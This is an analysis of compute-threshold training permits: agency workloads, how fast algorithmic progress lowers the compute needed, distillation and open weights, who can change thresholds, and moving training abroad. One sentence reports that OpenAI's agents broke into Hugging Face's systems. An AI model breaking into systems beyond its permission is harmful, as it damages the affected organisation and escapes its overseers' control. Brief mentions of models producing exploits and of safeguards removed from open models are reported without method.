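A newcomer's total budget will also fall more slowly than the price of the final run. After four years at Epoch AI's rate, the $900 million to $2 billion that a newcomer might spend on research computing today would fall to between $180 million and $410 million. A team of 100 would still cost at least $50 million a year in salaries, which by then would be more than the cost of the final run.

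If the rate held, a run of 10^26, which costs $200 million today, would cost $20 million after almost six years, in about 2032. A run of 10^25 costs that much now, so the earlier estimates for that size should roughly apply to 10^26 in 2032. About 25 organisations would want to enter instead of 14. A strict permit would screen out about six a year instead of three, and a light one about one a year instead of fewer than one. The numbers could be higher, since a model of that size would be ordinary by then and more organisations might want to train one.

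Paperwork is one reason the losses would grow. The $6 million application adds 3% to the cost of a run today. In four years, when the run costs $41 million, it would add about 15% unless the agency simplified its forms.

### More applications for the same staff

An agency receives applications for runs, so its workload depends on the number of models more than on the number of developers. Suppose an agency opens at the start of 2027 and can decide 30 applications a year. If every new model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's forecasts needs one permit, the queue at the end of 2029 would look like this:

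| Scenario | Applications, 2027–2029 | Still waiting | Wait before a new review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 51 | 0 | None |
| Median, if half the runs are in the agency's country | 103 | 18 | 7 months |
| Median, worldwide | 205 | 115 | Almost 4 years |
| Aggressive, worldwide | 448 | 358 | 12 years |

Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the agency would keep up in 2027 and have only about four applications waiting at the end of 2028, even if it handled every run in the world. The same staff could be more than sufficient or badly overloaded, depending on which forecast is right. The real workload would probably be higher than the table suggests, because developers would also need permits for failed runs that never lead to a released model.

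A four-year queue would keep out entrants even if the agency approved everyone it reviewed, because developers would not wait that long to start a training run. If the law instead treated a lack of response as approval, more than half of the 205 runs in the worldwide median case would start without a review.

The agency could also keep up by reviewing each application less thoroughly. With 50 people each working 220 days a year, it could spend about 370 person-days on each of 30 applications. The median forecast implies about 78 applications a year worldwide in 2028 and 2029, which would leave about 140 person-days for each.

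Kumar and Manning suggest that governments hire more staff and lighten the requirements for less risky models, or exempt some models. A permit agency could start by reusing parts of its earlier reviews. Much of an application concerns the developer's security and its ability to shut down a run, which may change little from one model to the next. If inspectors checked these once a year, a leading company's fourth application would take less time, and a newcomer would not have to wait behind four full reviews of that company.

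## How soon can the same capability be reached below the threshold?

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will probably take less than 10^25 within seven months to two years. Cheaper computing brings more developers above a fixed threshold, but better training methods keep more of them below it by reducing the operations needed for the same result. A newcomer that only wants to match last year's best models may therefore never need a permit.

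As algorithmic efficiency improves, reaching a given capability takes less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP now will take 3 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in two. Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from about threefold to about 60-fold.

### How fast the requirement falls

The standard estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected test results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and an older collection of texts. A model's error falls predictably with more parameters and data, so the researchers fitted that pattern and added a term for the date, which treats a newer model as if it were larger and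 trained on more data than it really was. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error rate halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly improvement of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

This estimate is now mostly out of date because it covers only pretraining and misses the later gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of three- to fourfold a year, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other is based on the price of running open models, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears.

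A newer study measured what models can do instead of how well they predict words. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model. They then assumed that the score depends on compute and on the quality of the developer's methods:

**C = k log F + b**

The capability score C is modeled as C = k ln F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

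The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models in three families. If k were 0.12, as it was for Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the same rise in b would mean a 12-fold improvement, and if it were 0.20, as for the Llama 2 family, the improvement would be 4.4-fold. Across the three families, the full range of uncertainty is from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

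The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of test scores, the researcher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels the researcher trusted most was about 60-fold.

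Some of the individual results are implausible. At one capability level, the compute requirement fell almost 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but developers had not discovered a tenfold saving in that week. After a critic objected, the researcher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44.

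Other problems are harder to remove. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and reasoning models use more computation to answer each question, which makes their training look more efficient than it is. The researcher's own overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it used for Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier. The newer model did better on tests but cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens to reach each answer.

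### Leading is harder than catching up

Estimates disagree partly because they measure two kinds of progress. Frontier progress is how much more a leading developer can get from the same compute with better methods. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it.

Followers have advantages that leaders lack. They know that the capability can be reached, and often roughly how. They can use the leader's model to generate training data, or hire people who worked on it. They may also need less compute, because a leader in a hurry may have used extra compute to make up for methods it had not worked out yet. The leader, meanwhile, may gain less from adding compute as its models get larger.

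Progress in training methods is also harder to measure at the frontier. A direct measurement would require training a model with old methods on today's budget. That would be expensive and produce a worse model than current methods would, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models instead.

The catch-up rate is usually the relevant one for a permit system, because it applies to newcomers trying to match an existing model. If an agency refused every application to train models beyond a certain capability, and no other country allowed it either, followers would have no model to copy and would have to make the discoveries themselves. A permit system can therefore delay a capability for everyone, even if it does little to keep the capability exclusive afterwards.

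### The time to a tenfold fall

Suppose a capability first takes F operations, the threshold is T, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. The number of years until the capability fits under the threshold is:

**ln(F/T) / ln g**

For a tenfold fall, this is ln 10 / ln g, or about 2.3 / ln g. The table applies this formula to a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027. The last column covers a run the size of Grok 4, with the threshold set at 10^26 FLOP.

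| Yearly improvement | Time to a tenfold fall | 10^26 capability drops below 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 capability drops below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | February 2029 | After 18 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | April 2028 | After 11 months |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | October 2027 | After 7 months |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | July 2027 | After 5 months |

If a capability first took only slightly more than 10^26 operations to train, the compute needed to reach it would fall below that threshold within weeks. A permit controls a capability for longer only if the first developer used far more compute than the threshold.

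If chip rental prices stayed the same, the cost of training would fall at the same rate as the compute required. A model that costs $200 million to train today would cost $67 million a year from now at the threefold rate and $12.5 million at the 16-fold rate. Lower chip prices would reduce the cost further.

These dates all assume that the rate is constant and applies equally to large and small runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that some innovations may save more compute at one scale than at another, but they had too little data to check this.

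### DeepSeek-V3 and the models after it

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and let anyone download its parameters. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of 10^26.

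In its technical report, DeepSeek said training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which it priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million. This figure became famous as the cost of the model, but it covers only the final run. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of the chips beyond those rented hours. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at the companies Denain and Wu examined, DeepSeek spent $24 million to $56 million on research computing in total. That is still far less than a newcomer would spend on a 10^26 run.

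OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months later and needed less than a sixth as much, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed close to GPT-4o, a newer and better model than GPT-4, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen by more than that.

The comparisons became more dramatic in 2025. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and updated R1 in May 2025. Moonshot, another Chinese company, makes the Kimi models. The scores in the table are from Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests.

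| Earlier model | FLOP | Score | Later model | FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

xAI would have needed a permit for Grok 4 under a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26. Less than seven months later, Moonshot reached the same score with about a ninetieth of the compute and would have needed a permit under neither.

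This comparison exaggerates the speed of progress. If the trend continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of thousands, far more than even MIRI estimates. xAI probably used much more compute than it needed for Grok 4, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The estimates for models trained with less compute may also leave out much of the refinement after pretraining, so Kimi K2.5 could have a higher total under a law that counted every phase.

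Even so, a regulator has little reason to care how much of the difference came from new methods and how much from xAI using more compute than it needed. An equally capable model existed, and its developer could have trained it without a permit.

### Who gains when training gets more efficient

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse how rising compute efficiency affects leaders and followers. They measure it as the performance gained per dollar of training, which combines algorithmic efficiency and the price of computing. When it rises, more organisations can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Each developer also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the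 performance effect.

If a very rich laboratory, a medium-sized company and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, the laboratory will be the first to reach a new capability. Further improvements will let the company reach it too, and eventually the hobbyist. But by then the laboratory will have used the same improvements to reach capabilities that neither of the others can afford. In reality, leaders also increase their budgets faster than anyone else, which should widen the gap.

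If Pilz and colleagues are right, dangerous abilities will usually appear first at the developers that spend the most, where regulators can look for them. They conclude that oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs already did with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Near the ceiling, extra compute helps little and followers catch up.

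The 2026 figures on open-weight models are a good test, but they leave out some developers who trail the leaders and keep their weights private.

| Who measured | What they compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
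| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2 with older closed models on hacking tasks. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

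The leaders have kept their advantage, as Pilz and colleagues expected. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in 2026, compared with about 7 points and three months in its earlier measurement. But the lead is short, and it may have shrunk in hacking, where AISI measured a lead of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Followers have stayed close behind even though the leading companies now publish few of their methods.

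The true lag could be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. Doubling Epoch AI's average would give about eight months. CAISI found a similar discrepancy using its own programming test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6.

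A lag of four to eight months fits the table's 16-fold and 60-fold rows better than its threefold row. The comparison is rough because few of the newest open models have a published compute estimate, and some may have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A company that can build a competitive product from a smaller training run has less reason to attempt one of 10^26 operations, so a permit at that threshold would keep out fewer companies. If a quarter of the entrants expected at that size chose smaller runs for this reason, the middle estimate of companies kept out by a strict permit would fall from 2.9 a year to about 2.1. Companies that made this choice would not count as kept out, though outsiders would find it hard to tell them from companies that shrank a run to avoid applying.

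### Copies that need no permit

Distillation, or training a new model on a stronger model's outputs, can keep the new model far below the threshold, because the EU's counting rule leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. If the stronger model is available only as a paid service, its owner can cut off customers who collect huge numbers of answers, and has a commercial reason to do so. Such customers are hard to detect when they spread their requests over many accounts.

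Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catch-up rate comes from distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues found an improvement of about fivefold when they included distilled models in their data and sixfold when they left them out. This comparison may understate the effect of distillation, because developers often do not disclose it, and some of the models counted as undistilled were probably distilled too.

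Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can run it, adapt it or remove its safeguards without training their own. AISI describes the loss of control as permanent, because the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Comparable models also become easier to run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

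One permit holder that publishes its model's parameters can undo the effect of refusing permits to many others. An agency could forbid publication in the permit, or allow it only after a delay for testing. Neither condition would bind a developer who reached the same capability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because that developer would not need a permit. To cover such models, a government would need release rules based on capability, regardless of training compute.

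*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about treaties. Inspectors who want to catch every attempt to train a model with a given capability must monitor more and more computing over time, or monitor a great deal from the start. The equivalent for a permit system is lowering the threshold, which would require smaller companies to get permits.

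### Can newer models defend against older ones?

Even if a capability will spread, the months before it does could be valuable. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their stronger models for defence, for example to find flaws in software before attackers with weaker models do. A permit system could help by ensuring that officials know what these developers have built and can warn the people who need to prepare.

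The 2026 tests give this idea some support. On a benchmark that asks models to attack flaws in Chrome's browser engine, CAISI scored the open model GLM-5.2 at 21% and the closed model Claude Mythos Preview at 57%. A software company with access to the closed model could find and repair flaws that attackers using the open one would miss. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

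But a security fix protects only the people who install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so attackers could use them to find the flaws. Even with a better model, a defender would have remained exposed unless the defender shortened the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

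Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The disagreement is partly about who is defending, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack and most hospitals do not.

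Defenders are worse off in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Developing and distributing a treatment also takes much longer than the four to eight months by which open models trail. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. A few months' warning is of limited use against abilities like these, and a permit required only of the first developer to reach them would leave most of the danger in place.

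## Should the threshold rise or fall over time?

Every year, a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would cover more developers, and fewer capabilities would require a permit to develop, so an agency would have to consider raising or lowering it.

Raising the threshold over time keeps the number of applicants small but lets older capabilities spread. Lowering it keeps those capabilities behind the permit but brings in many more applicants, most of them small. The choice depends on the permit's purpose. Officials who want to examine the most advanced models before anyone else has them should raise the threshold as the leading developers advance. Officials who want to keep a particular ability scarce, such as help with making a weapon, should lower it as that ability takes less compute to train.

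### A threshold that follows the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold is a share of the largest training run to date, so it rises whenever someone does a bigger one. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning sketch a version in which a regulator would look up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. Its rules would then cover any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much compute. The table gives their median forecasts for the number of new models covered each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

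| Share of the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| A tenth | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| About a thirtieth | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

Under a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP, the forecast rises from about 17 new models in 2026 to about 34 in 2028. If the threshold is instead set at a tenth of the largest model's compute, the forecast stays level because each tenfold band of model sizes holds about the same number of models, and one band always lies above the threshold. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest has been less steady, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

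The main weakness of tying the threshold to the largest training run is that a company's duties depend on its rivals' secrets. The largest publicly known run is still Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of one tenth would be 5 × 10^25. Fenwick, the invented start-up, would need a permit for its original plan of 1.02 × 10^26. But if a leading company had secretly finished a run of 2 × 10^27 last month, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, and Fenwick would have no way of knowing that it didn't need a permit.

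The agency could collect reports from leading developers and publish the threshold every quarter. Anyone could then multiply it by ten to learn the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Rounding the threshold to steps such as 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 would partly hide that size. Foreign developers might not report, in which case the agency would have to rely on rough estimates of their runs.

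The largest run to date can only grow, so an unexpected change in the threshold would normally free Fenwick from having to apply. Fenwick could still wait 60 days for a permit it turned out not to need, or delay its run in the hope that a rival's next one would raise the threshold.

A single wasteful run would also raise a relative threshold for every developer. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above a tenth of Grok 4's compute. If xAI had used twice as much compute to get the same result, OpenAI would not have needed a permit for the better model. Kumar and Manning point out that whether to use a relative threshold depends on whether a model is risky because of the compute behind it or because of how close it is to the frontier.

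### The case for a low threshold

The lowest thresholds come from people who want to stop leading developers as well as newcomers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would in effect need a permit. They would submit their code and data in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the training site, would have to approve the run in writing.

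If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $200 million, as estimated earlier, a run of 10^24 costs about $2 million and one of 10^22 about $20,000, so many university groups would have to apply for a permit. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these figures. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at every mental task. The researchers compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. They think today's models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. They also assume the treaty would take one or two years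 to come into force, by which time a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more powerful model.

Better training methods would normally force the threshold down every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Their proposed treaty would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and at that rate the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the researchers consider undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore propose banning most research into better training methods, so that the threshold can stay where it is. Without such a ban, a national permit office would have to keep lowering its threshold or accept that models trained below it will become more capable.

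Other proposals also start low. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Wasil would allow development above 10^24 FLOP only in a single multinational consortium, and Bilge would allow it above 10^23 only in a joint laboratory. ControlAI chose 10^25 for its training licence and would leave later changes to an AI Safety Board, without saying which way the threshold should move. To deal with better methods, ControlAI would ban certain abilities even in models below the threshold.

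An agency could also lower the threshold by formula. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP at 2026 efficiency. But there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, and published estimates of the yearly improvement range from threefold to 60-fold. After two years, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the lowest estimate and 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP under the highest.

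### Objections to going low

When MIRI published its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that 10^24 is far below anything regulators treat as the frontier, so politicians may dismiss it. The reader hoped the proposal would succeed and suspected that regulators had chosen their thresholds for political rather than safety reasons. The objection is a prediction about politics and doesn't show that 10^24 is the wrong number.

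Another reader's objection is harder to answer. They argue that if someone could build a superintelligent AI with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, no government could enforce the limit, so the plan shouldn't depend on enforcing it. Enforcement is already difficult at MIRI's figures. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, although 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

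*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises a third objection, that smaller general-purpose models have not yet posed extreme risks, so covering them would burden developers and regulators for little benefit. This argument was stronger when the article came out, before Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with far less compute. The article also gives a reason to set the threshold somewhat low, which is that refinements after training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would.

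### Who can change the number?

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which updates parts of a law without passing a new one. Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. A change would therefore normally take three to six months even after the Commission had its text ready.

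So far, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their models are risky. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

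In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although he expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. The threshold appears to have been the same in early December. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones available, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve. But it also requires the Commission to take better algorithms into account, which suggests lowering it.

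California's SB 53 is slower to change. The Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature has to pass an amendment. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would usually change the threshold in January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. No amendment to the 10^26 threshold appears to have passed by December 2026.

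Other laws and proposals would give officials more freedom to change the threshold. The revoked Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Secretary to update its threshold regularly, and the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency do so. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

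The speed of a change matters more when the threshold falls than when it rises. An agency that lowers it suddenly could make a lawful training run unlicensed halfway through, so a permit law would need to exempt runs already under way. Newcomers would also find it harder to raise money if investors feared the threshold might drop before training began.

### Three policies to 2030

The table below compares a threshold fixed at 10^26, one raised to stay at a tenth of the largest run, and one lowered to keep pace with better methods. The figures are worldwide, for the end of each year, and use these inputs:

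- The largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, the size of Grok 4, and grows fourfold a year.
- The agency receives 15 applications a year for each tenfold step between the threshold and the largest run, following Kumar and Manning, and each developer files two.
- The compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and the lowered threshold falls at the same rate.

With these inputs, the largest run a year ago was a quarter of today's size, and better methods have since cut the compute needed to match it by two-thirds. A capability that is one year old therefore takes a twelfth of today's largest run, and one that is two years old takes a 144th. If F is the largest run, T the threshold and g the yearly improvement in methods, the age in years of the newest capability that needs no permit is:

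**ln(F/T) / ln(4g)**

The last column repeats the calculation with methods improving 16-fold a year, while the lowered threshold still falls only threefold.

| Policy | Year | Threshold (FLOP) | Applications a year | Developers applying | Age of newest capability that needs no permit | Age at 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2026 | 10^26 | 10 | 5 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Fixed | 2028 | 10^26 | 29 | 14 | 21 months | 13 months |
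| Fixed | 2030 | 10^26 | 47 | 23 | 35 months | 21 months |
| Raised | 2026 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 | 8 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Raised | 2028 | 8 × 10^26 | 15 | 8 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Raised | 2030 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 15 | 8 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Lowered | 2026 | 10^26 | 10 | 5 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Lowered | 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 43 | 21 | 32 months | 19 months |
| Lowered | 2030 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 75 | 38 | 56 months | 33 months |

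At the threefold rate, a developer without a permit in 2026 can match what the leaders had around April of that year. In 2030, it can still match only that level under the lowered threshold, but it can match the leaders of early 2028 under the fixed threshold and those of early 2030 under the raised one. So under a fixed threshold, developers without permits still gain capabilities, but more slowly than the leaders do.

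The ages depend on the leaders' runs continuing to grow fourfold a year, growth the public record has not shown since Grok 4. If growth stopped, a fixed threshold would stop covering the newest capabilities within 18 months at the threefold rate. The application counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI's median forecast implies about 78 new models above 10^26 in each of 2028 and 2029, more than twice the fixed row's figure for 2028.

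The count for the lowered threshold, 75, is the least reliable and probably far too low, because it comes from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. If the price of computing keeps falling by a third a year, a run at the lowered threshold might cost about $500,000 by 2030. The $6 million strict application used as an example earlier would then cost 12 times as much as the run. A developer could finish the run in 90 days on about 400 H100s, and Scher and colleagues are already unsure whether inspectors could find even a cluster of 1,000.

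An agency could also use more than one threshold, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests. It might require permits only for runs within a factor of ten of the largest run and ask everyone else above 10^26 for a short notice. In 2028 that would mean about 15 permit applications and 14 notices. Officials would still know who was training at the level of last year's leaders, though they could no longer refuse them permits.

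## Would developers move their training abroad?

A newcomer would probably save money by training abroad if a permit at home took longer than about three and a half months and the law did not cover its training in other countries. A company that already has data centres in several countries might move to avoid a wait of about three weeks. Moving a run to a country that requires no permit for it, known as training-location arbitrage, could reduce the number of large runs in one country without reducing the number worldwide.

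### Why a training run is easy to move

Developers can train a model on chips on another continent because no users are waiting for answers during training. A chatbot service works better near its users, who notice slow answers.

Developers could also send the training text and the finished model over a network. Fenwick, the invented start-up, plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the text takes up 68 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 15 hours. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up two terabytes, which Fenwick could copy home over the same connection in under half an hour.

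Several things still tie a run to a place:

- Chips are the hardest to replace. Fenwick needs 14,000 connected B300s, and few data centres anywhere have that many to spare.
- Those chips would draw about 28 megawatts, assuming two kilowatts each with servers and cooling. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* puts Singapore's total data centre capacity at about 1.6 gigawatts, so the run would use nearly 2% of it.
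- American export controls limit where advanced chips can go, and Washington can change them quickly.
- The unfinished model would sit on foreign servers, where a local employee might steal it or the host government might demand a copy.
- Most engineers can work remotely, but, as HSF Kramer note, export controls on a model can keep multinational teams from sharing it.
- A developer could lose its $50 million prepayment on chips at home by leaving.

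### Four ways for a law to reach the run

Whether moving training abroad helps a developer depends on what triggers the home country's law. The law could apply based on where the chips are, where the developer is based, where it sells the model, or where the chips come from.

| The law applies to | Does it reach a home company's run abroad? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips inside the country | No | All training abroad |
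| Developers based in the country | Yes | Foreign companies, including any that founders set up abroad to avoid the law |
| Models on sale in the country | Yes, once the model goes on sale | Models that a developer uses only itself or sells elsewhere |
| Chips made with the country's technology | Yes, if the run uses them | Runs on other countries' chips |

A government can combine these triggers, as the United States did in its November 2026 rule on remote access. The rule applies when a data centre abroad uses American chips to serve a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

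Regulators could also reach training abroad through cloud companies. As the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted, the cloud rule that the US government proposed in 2024 would have applied to training outside the United States that used American providers or their foreign resellers. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have gone further by controlling the parameters of certain advanced models, even those trained abroad, if the developer had used chips subject to US export rules. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

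### The EU AI Act as a worked case

The AI Act is triggered by the sale. It covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. Suppose Fenwick is American and its model is above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

| Fenwick trains in | Fenwick sells in | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| France | France | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks |
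| Malaysia | France | The same |
| France | Japan only | None for the model |
| Malaysia | Nowhere, because it uses the model only for its own research | None |

If Fenwick sells in France, it must also appoint a representative in the EU, because it is a foreign company. If it clearly excludes Europe from its sales and a French company builds a product on the model anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat the French company as the model's provider.

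Moving its training run from France to Malaysia would not change Fenwick's duties under the Act, so the Act gives developers no reason to train outside Europe. They can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers.

A training permit with the same trigger, sales in the EU, would work less well. If the EU required approval before training, Fenwick could still train in Malaysia without it. The Commission could then fine Fenwick or keep the model out of Europe, but the model would already exist, so the permit would effectively be a release licence for developers who train abroad.

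### Chinese developers have already moved

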